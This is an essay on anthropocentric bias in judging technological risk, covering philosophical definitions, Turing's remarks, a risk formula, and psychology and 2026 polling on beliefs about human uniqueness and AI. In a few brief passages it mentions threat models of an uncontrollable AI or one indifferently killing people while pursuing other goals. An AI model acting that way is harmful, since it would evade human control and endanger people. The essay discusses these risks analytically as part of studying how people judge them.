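# Anthropocentric bias in reasoning about the future and in judgements of technological risk

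## What the bias is supposed to be, and how it could enter a risk judgement

Anthropocentrism is the habit of placing human beings at the centre of an account of the world, or at the top of a scale of value. Environmental philosophers use the term mostly as a criticism. Anthropocentric bias is narrower. It is a systematic error in judgement caused by treating humans as the centre, the standard or the exception without good reason.

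Such an error could distort what people expect of advanced technology. Someone might believe that no machine will ever write good music because music is a human thing, or that people will survive any disaster because, unlike other species, they always find a way. Either belief would lower that person's estimate of how dangerous a technology could become. Other human-centred beliefs would raise it, such as the belief that an intelligent machine would crave power as an ambitious person does.

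### Three senses of anthropocentrism

Critics who call a view anthropocentric may be making quite different complaints. In *Three Types of Anthropocentrism* (2018), the philosopher Ben Mylius quoted ten definitions from environmental philosophy and objected that, together, they make the word look like a purely moral charge about human superiority. He distinguished three senses, all of which apply to paradigms, his term for the connected sets of assumptions and methods that people think with.

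A paradigm is perceptually anthropocentric if it relies on information from the human senses, as every human paradigm does. The human eye responds to light between roughly 380 and 800 nanometres, while birds and insects see outside that range. A microscope does not remove the limit, because a person still has to look at the image. Mylius supposes that dingoes likewise perceive the world dingo-centrically. Nobody can avoid this kind of anthropocentrism, so it makes little sense to call it an error.

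A paradigm is descriptively anthropocentric if it starts from humans or uses them as its reference point. Mylius compares this with heliocentrism in astronomy, which puts the sun at the centre of the solar system without claiming that it is the most valuable thing there. Some descriptive anthropocentrism is harmless, as when a textbook of human anatomy leaves out the crab's pincers. But Mylius also lists variants that can mislead a forecaster. One is extrapolation, where scholars develop a concept by studying humans and then apply it to everything (his example is Aristotle on rationality). Another is anchoring, which treats humans as the physical centre of the universe or the end product of evolution. A third is separation, which infers from a distinctive human capacity that humans are a different kind of thing from the rest of nature.

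Normative anthropocentrism concerns value and priority. Its active form is the claim that humans are superior, or the use of that claim to derive moral rules. Its passive form only narrows inquiry, because people who start from the human case tend to ask questions that fit humans. The active form overlaps with speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight solely because of its species. Critics use that word as an accusation, but some philosophers defend the practice. Battaglia, a philosopher at the University of Salento, argues that AI ethics and environmental ethics each depend on a different anthropocentric abstraction, so even the normative complaint can mean different things in different fields.

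For forecasting, the most important distinction is between description and value. "Humans will not go extinct" is a prediction that can be wrong, whereas "Human extinction would be worse than the extinction of any other species" is a value judgement, and whether it needs justification is a question for ethics.

### When a human-centred belief counts as a bias

A belief is biased only relative to some standard that it departs from. In *Bias*, Thomas Kelly (2022) defends a general account on which an objectionable bias is a systematic departure from an objective norm or standard of correctness. Kelly also recognises a neutral sense, in which a coin can be biased, but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against admitting any such sense. That dispute matters little here, because calling something an anthropocentric bias is by definition a criticism. Kelly also holds that whom people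 call biased depends on what they already believe about the topic, which matters more here. People who expect catastrophe from AI will tend to think the sceptics are biased, and the sceptics will tend to think the same of them. An accusation of bias therefore needs a standard that both sides could accept.

One way to test a judgement for bias is to compare it with what actually happened. Researchers can score forecasts of what machines will be able to do in this way, and they use the same method to identify superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on world events. The method doesn't work for human extinction, which has never happened and would leave nobody to score the forecasts. Another way is to compare the judgement with expert knowledge. If biologists know something about how species die out and the public believes otherwise about humans, the gap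 is evidence of error, provided that the experts do not share the bias.

The remaining standard is consistency, which requires people to treat relevantly similar cases alike. For example, psychologists accept that a person can pass a test without having the ability it measures (by cheating) and can fail it despite having the ability (from nerves). In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) observe that researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, look for ways to explain away a model's success but seldom ask whether something incidental caused its failure. Unless someone can justify this difference in treatment, Millière and Rathkopf take it as a sign of anthropocentric bias.

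A judgement can be wrong without being biased. A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a basketball referee who misapplies a rule equally to both teams, and so is incompetent but not biased. Similarly, a forecaster who underestimates every technology, from batteries to chess programs, is a poor forecaster, but the error need not have anything to do with humans. To find anthropocentric bias, a researcher has to find an error that appears or grows when human standing is at stake. The same review argues that people who follow misleading evidence are mistaken, not biased. People who long ago believed that the sun circles the earth were fitting their beliefs to what they could see.

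The psychologists Hahn and Harris (2014) set out a demanding version of these requirements in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*. They argue that a harmful bias must be wrong on average, be wrong across a broad range of contexts, and reduce accuracy. They suggest that most research on bias fails to meet at least one of these requirements. They also separate estimating a probability from deciding to act on it. If missing a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, then acting on any probability above about 1% gives the best result on average. Someone who presses for precautions against an unlikely disaster may therefore have estimated its probability accurately.

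### Turing's suspicion

The idea that human pride might distort judgements about machines goes back to the beginnings of computing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator reads typed answers and tries to tell a machine from a person. Among the objections he answered was one he called "heads in the sand", which holds that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope they are impossible. Turing wrote that few people put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the matter. In his view, people like to believe that Man is superior to the rest of creation, and would most like to show that he is necessarily superior, because then he could never lose "his commanding position". Turing thought this feeling was likely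 to be "quite strong in intellectual people", because they value the power of thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it.

Turing had been more cautious in a 1948 report on intelligent machinery, where he wrote that unwillingness to admit a rival to human intellect was as common among intellectual people as among others, though they had more to lose. He gave no evidence for the stronger version in 1950.

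In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, Turing said he expected that humans would "feel greatly humbled" as a species if machines overtook them, even if people kept control, perhaps by cutting the electricity whenever it mattered. He compared this to being superseded by the pig or the rat. Everyone accepts that this could happen in theory, but nobody worries about it because people expect it to take millions of years, if it happens at all. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

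These remarks are hypotheses, and only the 1950 one bears on forecasting. According to that remark, people want humans to have no rivals, and so they judge rivals less likely than the evidence warrants. That would be motivated reasoning, or reasoning steered by what one wants to be true. The 1951 remark is about feeling humbled, and a person can predict an event correctly, as Turing evidently hoped to do, and still feel humbled by it.

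The general evidence for this step is weaker than its fame suggests. Hahn and Harris report that decades of well-controlled laboratory experiments have mostly failed to show that people judge an outcome more likely simply because they want it. Predictions of football results at the 2002 and 2006 World Cups fitted better with an effect of attention than with wishful thinking, as first supposed. People gathered more information about the team that had been brought to their notice. Several experiments even found that people gave bad outcomes higher probabilities. A wish can still affect belief indirectly, by influencing what a person reads and remembers. So Turing may have been right about the result, but wishes may produce it less directly than he thought.

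Turing himself offered a rival explanation that does not involve pride. He suggested that people who say a machine will never be kind, fall in love or do something really new are generalising from experience. They see thousands of machines in their lives, all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and hardly varying in their behaviour, and conclude that all machines must be like that. Turing thought this sample was too small, and compared their reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. By the reviewer's argument about the sun and the earth, such reasoning would be a mistake but not a bias, because it is still based on evidence.

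In another talk from about 1951, Turing predicted opposition from intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job". That fear could produce the same resistance in someone with no opinion about how humans rank against other beings.

New evidence ought to separate these explanations. People who generalise from dull machines should change their minds when they meet better ones, while people who are protecting human standing should find a reason why the new achievement does not count. Turing noticed something like this. He wrote that when someone describes a method by which a machine could do what critics say it cannot, the critics tend to find the method "rather base". This reaction does not prove that they are protecting human standing, because the method sometimes matters. A program that looks up stored answers, for example, will fail on any question outside its store. The forecasts that AI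 experts have made since then offer a more direct test of what Turing said about intellectuals.

### Where the bias could enter an estimate

A bias changes a risk judgement only if it changes one of the quantities that go into it. For a given technology and a given ability, the judgement has three parts:

risk = P(capability) × P(harm given capability) × severity

The capability term is the probability that the technology reaches the ability in question, such as doing scientific research unaided. The harm term is the probability that serious harm follows if it does. Because this probability is conditional on the capability, the formula holds even if capability and harm are not independent. Severity is how bad that harm would be. It is greatest for an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

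Modest errors in the same direction compound. Suppose the correct probabilities are 50% for capability and 20% for harm given capability, which makes the chance of harm 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. A person who halves both probabilities gets 25% and 10%. Neither looks outlandish beside the correct figure, but together they give a 2.5% chance of harm, a quarter of the correct value. If the same person also judges the harm to be half as bad as it would be, their estimate of the expected loss is an eighth of what it should be.

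Opposite errors can hide each other. If someone halves the capability figure and doubles the harm figure, the answer is still 10%, so a study that measures only the total could miss two large biases. The errors are less likely to cancel when one belief causes both. Someone who thinks the human mind cannot be imitated will probably doubt both that a machine could match people and that it could defeat them.

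Several human-centred beliefs could move the terms:

| Term | Belief or habit | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Human uniqueness belief: some abilities belong to humans alone, and no animal or machine can share them | Down |
| Capability | Measuring machines by human tests and human methods | Down if the machine works differently; up if a good score means less for a machine than for a person |
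| Harm given capability | Human exceptionalism: humans are separate from nature and not subject to the rules that govern other species | Down |
| Harm given capability | Anthropomorphism: attributing human motives or feelings to something that is not human | Up if people imagine hatred or ambition; down if they imagine loyalty or conscience |
| All three | Belief that humanity's place or time is special | Either way |
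| Severity | Special concern for human survival | Up |
| Severity | Belief that humanity does not deserve to survive | Down |

The usual check on the belief about place and time is the Copernican principle, the working assumption that our place or time is not special unless evidence shows that it is. The two beliefs about severity may be values rather than errors. Because anthropocentric beliefs can raise or lower a risk estimate, evidence that people are anthropocentric would not by itself show that they underestimate technological risk. Once a machine has demonstrated an ability, the capability term is 1, and any remaining disagreement is about harm and severity.

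The formula covers one route to harm at a time. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) points out that extinction could come by any of several routes, and that people misjudge combined probabilities. They overestimate the chance that seven events of 90% probability will all occur (about 48%), and underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events of 10% probability will occur (about 52%). Someone could therefore judge each danger fairly and still underestimate the total risk, even without anthropocentric bias.

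### Anthropocentrism and anthropomorphism

Writers sometimes use "anthropomorphic" and "anthropocentric" to mean the same thing, but Millière and Rathkopf distinguish the two biases in the case of language models. Anthropomorphic bias is attributing human qualities to a model without justification. Anthropocentric bias is, roughly, holding a model to human standards without justification and refusing to admit that real competence could look different from ours. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers fall into the second bias out of a reasonable wish to avoid the first.

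Some practices can be called both anthropomorphic and anthropocentric. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe anthropomorphism as an automatic response that occurs even in people with advanced technical expertise. One anthropomorphic assumption they identify in research is that developers should evaluate language models on tests originally meant for humans. Unjustified use of such tests is also anthropocentric by Millière and Rathkopf's definition. The labels overlap because both errors take the human case as the template. A human test could make a model look more or less capable than it is, and neither label settles which, though a risk estimate depends on it.

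Avoiding anthropomorphism does not guarantee a better estimate of harm, either. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject both the picture of an AI that hates people and the picture of a mere mechanism that misunderstands its instructions. They expect a new kind of entity, indifferent to humanity and likely to kill people as a side effect of pursuing other ends. Their argument is about harm given capability and must be judged on its own evidence, but it shows that someone can set aside imagined human motives and still arrive at a high estimate.

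### What the standard lists of biases include

If anthropocentric bias were a well-established influence on judgements of catastrophe, one would expect to find it in the surveys of such influences. The best-known is Yudkowsky's chapter, which appeared in the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It has ten headings: availability, hindsight bias, black swans, the conjunction fallacy, confirmation bias, anchoring, the affect heuristic, scope neglect, overconfidence and bystander apathy. Anthropocentric bias is not among them. (Yudkowsky's other chapter in the volume, on artificial intelligence, does begin with anthropomorphic bias.)

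A few passages come close to describing such a bias. Yudkowsky suggests that the unpleasantness of extinction may drive people to look for arguments that humanity will survive, without searching as frantically for reasons it would not. This resembles Turing's objection, but fear of death could explain it without any sense of human superiority. He also notes that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced one, which doesn't involve pride either. He reports, as an anecdotal observation, the opposite attitude in people who would never hurt a child but who hear about an existential risk and say that perhaps the human species doesn't deserve to survive.

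Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, drew up a shorter list in 2018 for a draft research agenda on AI and human survival. A prospective co-author asked him to remove it, worried that academic AI researchers would not know the psychology, and Critch released it separately years later. He chose effects that had replicated when many others in psychology had not. Two of them, the illusion of control and insensitivity to scale, might stop developers from noticing that they had built a system nobody could stop. Three more, sticking with a failing project, growing fond of what is familiar, and optimism bias, might lead them to trust such a system too much. Anthropocentric bias is missing from this list as well.

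The illusion of control and optimism bias are the biases most similar to anthropocentric bias, and the evidence for them is substantial. Critch cites an analysis of 53 experiments on the illusion of control. But those experiments concern individuals, and so does optimism bias, which Critch defines as people's tendency to think themselves less at risk than their peers of things like cancer, divorce or a car accident. Humanity has no peers to compare itself with except other species, and a person who is too optimistic about avoiding divorce need not be too optimistic about avoiding extinction. Applying these findings to the species is a guess until someone tests it.

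The bias's absence from both lists is only weak evidence against it, because neither author set out to be complete and Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed yet. But anyone who alleges anthropocentric bias cannot cite the established catalogue as support. Yudkowsky also warned readers against using his own list as a weapon, since every uncomfortable truth will seem to match at least one known error. He thought some charges were safer than others. A critic who alleges the conjunction fallacy, for example, will naturally go on to name the details that make the story improbable. A charge of anthropocentric bias doesn't point to such details, so the critic has to say which estimate is wrong, in which direction, and by what standard.

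## Belief in human uniqueness and how the public sees machines

People who believe that some abilities are uniquely human may underestimate what machines will be able to do. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people react when machines come close to matching abilities that seem uniquely human. But most measured what people value, like or feel, and very few measured how likely people thought any outcome was.

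### How a machine's success could threaten people

The proposed mechanism comes from social identity theory, the idea that people identify with a group and define it by contrast with other groups. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin wondered whether AI had become one of those other groups. According to Simmons's article for Stanford's business school, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they got the idea from reactions to AlphaGo, a program that was beating the world's top players of the board game Go. People discussing the news often seemed defensive, and the conversation tended to turn to what AI could not yet do.

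Suppose someone sees strategic thinking as distinctly human, and then a program beats the best human strategists. Strategy no longer separates people from machines, and the person feels this as a loss, which psychologists call a threat to distinctiveness. The person then puts more weight on something the program lacks, such as humour or love, and decides that this is what makes us human. Machines now do well at language, reason and logic, which, according to Monin, people named as the defining human traits when they compared themselves with animals.

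The reaction affects a person's risk estimate only if they also conclude that machines will never acquire the newly important trait, or that a machine without it can't do much harm. Neither conclusion follows from the reaction itself. A person could decide that love is the essence of humanity and still expect machines to outperform people at everything else, including war.

Santoro and Monin called the reaction the "AI Effect", a term that already had another meaning. In the older sense, the AI effect is the habit of no longer counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess seemed to demand intelligence until computers became good at it, and then many people called it mere calculation. Monin heard people similarly dismiss newer systems as "just mimicry and pattern matching". The older effect concerns the credit people give to machines, while Santoro and Monin's concerns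 what people consider important in humans, and either can happen without the other.

Dismissing a machine's achievement as mere calculation is not always a mistake, since the machine's method can matter. It distorts a forecast only if someone who dismisses chess this way also underestimates what more calculation could achieve.

### What people rate as essential to being human

Santoro and Monin tested their idea in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023. They started from a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI could already do in some form: doing computations, using language, implementing rules, forecasting the future, using logic, communicating, recognising faces, remembering things, sensing temperatures and detecting sounds. The other ten were having culture, holding beliefs, having a sense of humour, being moral, being spiritual, having desires, feeling happy,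 feeling love, having a personality and having relationships.

Two hundred people first rated how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 attributes, which were divided into a "shared" list and a "distinctive" list. The gap between the ratings for humans and AI was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones, so the division matched what ordinary people thought. In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

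The remaining studies addressed other explanations. One examined whether the effect came from thinking about a non-human thing in human terms, and another whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, participants read no article, but a mention that AI was advancing still produced the same shift.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the shared attributes. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that participants rated the distinctive attributes as more essential but did not rate logic, memory or language as any less so. "Moving the goalposts" is therefore a poor description of the result, because participants did not abandon the old criteria.

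The shift could also have an explanation that doesn't involve feeling threatened. Reading about AI invites people to compare it with humans, which draws attention to the differences. Similarly, someone asked what makes a bicycle a bicycle just after reading about motorcycles will probably mention the pedals, but not out of defensiveness. The article about trees does not rule this out, since trees resemble people too little to invite much comparison. Neither Simmons nor the SPSP summary gives the size of the shift, so it is hard to judge how much there is to explain.

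The shift cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can, because no fact settles how essential humour is to being human. But the 200 people in the first study also rated capability, which can be checked, and they rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, including doing computations and remembering things. Taken literally, that is false, since a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person. Perhaps some participants meant that only a person really understands a sum. But if they meant their ratings literally, this incidental finding is better evidence that people underestimate machines than the AI Effect is.

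### Studies in which belief in uniqueness weakened

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* reports three experiments with 920 participants. Participants who saw more agency in robots, meaning the capacity to act and plan for oneself, regarded agency as less important to being human. Santoro and Monin had expected this kind of downgrading but did not find it. The results may differ because their participants read about AI in general, whereas these experiments changed how people saw one particular trait.

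Oliver Jacobs, Farid Pazhoohi and Alan Kingstone asked 133 adults about their minds' capacity to act and to feel, before and after showing them examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions. According to a summary by pilyoung, in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, participants rated their own minds higher after seeing the examples but rated the human mind as less unique. The higher self-ratings look like self-protection, but the lower ratings of human uniqueness look like people revising their view of humanity after learning about machines, as an unbiased person would.

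Teenagers who use AI more see a smaller difference between humans and machines. Pan, Xu and Ward, in *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. On scales from 0 to 10, the teenagers gave humans an average of 8.4 for planning and acting on purpose and gave AI 4.6. For the capacity to feel, the averages were 8.7 and 2.7. Heavier users rated AI higher on both but rated humans about the same as other teenagers did. The survey cannot show whether using AI changed their views or whether teenagers who already thought well of AI used it more. Heavier users were also more inclined to see human qualities in non-human things generally, so the smaller gap they see is not necessarily more accurate.

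Hye-young Kim of the London School of Economics studied whether humanlike AI might make people seem more like machines. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes this research, which comprised five main experiments. If Kim is right, contact with humanlike AI can blur the boundary between humans and machines by changing how people see humans as well as how they see machines.

After meeting capable machines, people may place more value on the traits that machines lack, place less value on the traits that machines share, or come to think humans are less special altogether. A theory of threatened identity can explain any of these reactions, so it is of little use to forecasters until someone can specify in advance which one will occur.

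### Art labelled as the work of a machine

To test how beliefs about who made an artwork affect people's judgements of it, researchers show everyone the same painting but tell some people that a person made it and others that AI did. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews this literature. The AI label lowers how much people like a painting and how beautiful, profound and valuable they find it, even when they say that they can't tell the works apart. Similar labels reduce the appeal of music and the credibility of news headlines.

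In one of the experiments they review, the AI label lowered people's ratings of creativity and awe, most of all among those who believed that creativity is uniquely human. Few studies connect a belief in human uniqueness to a judgement about a particular work in this way. But the judgement is an evaluation, and people value the effort behind a work and the connection it gives them to its maker. A person who cares about these has a reason to prefer the human painting even if the two images are identical, so the preference may be human-centred without being mistaken.

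Chen and colleagues have more telling evidence from a factual judgement, whether a human or AI made a picture. They analysed an online test in which a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and 11,123 people guessed which ones a human had made. The median respondent got 60% right. After adjusting for differences between pictures and between people, Chen and colleagues found that respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. This held as much for AI-generated favourites as for human-made ones. Yet the two pictures people most often named as their favourites were both AI-generated.

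Even among the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated work as their favourite, compared with 60% of those most favourable. In every group, from the most hostile to the most favourable, between a third and two fifths of respondents chose an AI-generated favourite that they believed a human had made.

One possible reason is that people take a picture's beauty as evidence that a human made it. A person who reasons this way will have trouble discovering that machines can make beautiful pictures, because they will credit each successful one to a human. They will then miss the examples that would count against their belief in human uniqueness, and will underestimate what machines can already do.

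The direction of influence is uncertain. Respondents chose their favourites after judging all the pictures, so some may have liked the ones they had already decided were made by humans. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment on poetry, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who had written it. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale raised the chance of a "human" guess by 11.5 percentage points, but people rated the AI-generated poems higher on average, so preference was a poor guide to authorship. Pride is not necessarily the cause. Until recently, people wrote nearly all good poems, and a reader who relies on that experience makes the kind of mistake that Turing attributed to those who had met only dull machines.

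Exposure to AI art may also change how people judge human art. *Moving the Goal Posts* compared art discussions on Reddit and reviews on the website Artnet from before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, writers gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. In an experiment from the same paper, participants who evaluated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one placed more importance on such criteria than participants who saw only human-made sculptures. Santoro and Monin's result is similar but concerns humanity rather than art. Wounded pride could explain the shift, but a simpler explanation is that when technical polish becomes easy to produce, critics can learn less about an artist from it and sensibly look for something else.

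### Robots that are just like people

Present machines lack many human abilities, so someone who denies them those abilities may be right. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people about imaginary robots that match humans perfectly in appearance and mind. If people judged such robots by their capabilities, they should treat them much as they treat other people.

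In the first of the six experiments, 204 participants saw either a picture of a present-day robot or a photograph of a person. The researchers told some of those who saw the photograph that it showed a human, and others that it showed an advanced humanoid robot. People felt less comfortable about interacting with the supposed robot than with the human, but more comfortable than with the present-day robot. In later experiments, the researchers traced this discomfort to participants' belief that the robots lacked qualities such as consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. Participants' beliefs about biological origin explained why they thought so. When the researchers described the robots as capable of consciousness, people became more comfortable, but their concerns about human distinctiveness remained.

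De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots human capacities "as it suits them". That conclusion is too strong for most of the experiments. Even if a robot behaved exactly like a person, we might not know whether it was conscious, and someone who thinks that consciousness depends on living tissue can say so without wanting to protect humanity. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists and philosophers struggle to verify qualities such as consciousness.

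Their last experiment better supports the charge of motivated reasoning. When the researchers presented the robots as workers in hazardous environments, participants were less willing to accept that the robots could comprehend being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to meat-eating, since people judge kangaroos less capable of suffering when they are labelled as food animals. The comparison is plausible, but participants might also have assumed that no manufacturer would build a sense of harm into a robot meant for dangerous work.

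These denials would have little effect on an estimate of catastrophe even if they were all errors, because a machine does not need a soul to design a weapon and might be more dangerous without empathy. Evidence that people under threat also underrate what machines can do would matter more.

In *Defending Human Identity*, Wang (2026) reports that across ten studies, people who saw relations between humans and AI as zero-sum, so that any gain for AI is a loss for humans, felt that AI threatened human identity more. They responded by denying AI's competence and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI outperformed people and when the task was one that humans and AI share, and weaker when the task was dangerous. This is close to the reaction Turing described, and it bears on the capability term because a person who won't admit that a machine is competent now may well underestimate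 its future abilities. But Wang studied resistance to using AI, and judging a machine's competence at a task is different from predicting what machines will be able to do in ten years.

### People who believe strongly in human uniqueness

Experiments measure the average effect of an article or a label on participants. Researchers can also measure how strongly each person believes in human uniqueness and see what correlates with that belief. Giger, Piçarra and colleagues (2024), in *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale*, built a questionnaire to measure this belief. It measures a person's tendency to deny that social robots, which are designed to interact with people, could have the features people consider the hallmarks of being human.

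Giger and colleagues tested the scale in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants. They used the first two studies, with 204 and 330 people, to check that the questions belonged together. In a third study, with 187 people, scores correlated with negative attitudes towards robots, religiosity and interest in science fiction. In the remaining four, with between 60 and 100 people each, scores correlated with how much warmth people saw in robots, emotional reactions to robots, perspective taking, and attitudes towards developing robots with human features.

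People who believe more firmly in human uniqueness tend to have more negative attitudes towards robots. If the belief simply made people feel safe, the firmest believers should be relaxed about robots. Their hostility might express contempt for machines as well as fear of them, and the scale was not designed to distinguish the two.

The experiments that Giger and colleagues review suggest that fear is at least part of it. In one, people felt their identity more threatened by a robot that closely resembled a human than by a more obviously mechanical one, but only after learning that robots could outperform humans at various physical and mental tasks. In another, people were more uncomfortable about robots replacing them in emotional work than in work that mainly requires thinking. Other experimenters found that machines made people uneasy when they appeared able to feel, but not when they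 merely appeared able to plan and act. In each case people were more disturbed when machines came closer to the supposed human core. (The reaction is not necessarily a sensible guide to danger, since a machine's ability to plan is probably more relevant to how much damage it could do.)

### What predicts fear of AI

The largest of these studies, Dong, Conway and colleagues' *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each country, about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants first rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good member of each occupation should be. They then rated how far AI, at its full potential, could display these traits, and finally how afraid they would be of seeing AI do each job.

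Fear tended to rise with the mismatch between the first two ratings. Someone who thinks that a care worker must be very warm and that AI could never be warm tends to fear AI care workers more than someone who thinks AI could be warm. Differences between countries in what people expect of a job and of AI also predicted the differences in fear, as Dong and colleagues had specified before collecting the data.

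Belief in human uniqueness could raise or lower an estimate of risk, because it lowers one probability in the risk formula and raises another. Someone who believes that only humans can be warm and fair will rate machines as low in capability. But if employers are going to use machines in jobs that need these qualities anyway, the same belief is a reason to expect harm. That harm would be bad care or an unfair verdict, however, so fears of it are weak evidence of whether people expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

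Fear of AI varies widely by region. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 47% of North Americans worried about harmful AI, compared with 25% of Southeast Asians and 11% of East Asians. Any explanation of attitudes to machines based on universal human pride has to account for these differences.

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 1,110 members of the German public with those of 119 academic AI experts on 71 scenarios, in areas ranging from healthcare and employment to art and warfare. Participants judged each scenario's likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The study later appeared in the journal *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

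The experts generally considered the scenarios more likely than the public did, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value. The two groups had similar views about AI in medical diagnosis and its use by criminals, but they disagreed about AI deciding legal cases and making political decisions.

Belief in human uniqueness could produce that combination, but so could unfamiliarity with the technology. People who don't follow a technology often underestimate how fast it is advancing, and may also distrust it because they gain little from it. Brauner and colleagues compared two groups' opinions using four ratings, none of which measured how special people think humans are. The experts can also be wrong. They may be better judges of what AI can do than of how much weight society should give to its risks, which is partly a question of values.

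### Public concern in autumn 2026

Recent American polls show little sign that belief in human uniqueness is making most people complacent about AI. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September 2026, 38% of adults said they were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and only 11% were not concerned at all. In the same poll, 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

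The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research got similar answers in a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers.

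The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). In an earlier Pew survey, *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities* (2025), 36% said that people had made AI out to be a smaller deal than it really is, and only 21% said a bigger deal. Respondents expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming relationships. Most didn't want it to give religious guidance or predict whether a couple would fall in love, though many were happy for it to help forecast the weather and catch financial criminals.

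These preferences match the division in Santoro and Monin's list fairly well, since it classes faith and love as distinctively human and forecasting as shared with machines. People who hold them want to protect a human domain. They can want this while expecting machines to become very powerful, and may even want it because they expect that.

Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Some of the 52% may think of machines as mere tools that cannot pose a danger of their own, which would be a human-centred error if machines can. But many people have suffered from others' misuse of technology, and that experience alone could explain the result.

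The public may have an anthropocentric bias despite its high concern about AI, since people might worry even more without that bias. The polls were also taken at an unusual time, and Quinnipiac's summary refers to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Fear of unemployment is another possible explanation for hostility to AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as optimistic about AI's scientific advances but concerned that it may take jobs. A truck driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving truck has a reason to dislike AI regardless of his views on human nature.

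### Whether uniqueness beliefs change estimates of risk

People can worry about extinction without thinking it probable, since even a small chance of it can be worth worrying about. Some pollsters have asked more directly about likelihood. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

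A quarter of all voters in the poll considered extinction from AI likely but did not put AI among their top issues. This is the nearest thing to complacency in these polls, and it doesn't come from a low estimate of the risk. Perhaps these voters did not mean "likely" seriously, thought nothing could be done, or cared more about prices this year. A belief that humans are special would not obviously produce this response.

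None of these polls measures belief in human uniqueness, so they cannot show whether people who hold that belief give lower probabilities. A psychological study described in PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* used a new scale to measure views on "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The researchers compared these views with personality, social competence, self-esteem, loneliness and interest in technology, but they did not ask about human uniqueness either.

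The closest link between belief in human uniqueness and attitudes to AI comes from research on religion. *God or the machine* (2026) surveyed 1,021 people in Chile and found that more religious people were more anxious about AI. It then asked 411 religious Americans how much they saw AI as a threat, and tested whether moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his own image, or an aversion to "playing God" explained the connection. The belief about God's image is clearly a belief in human uniqueness. Across the two studies, more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI, and the paper suggests that social identity and moral attitudes to interfering with nature may be responsible.

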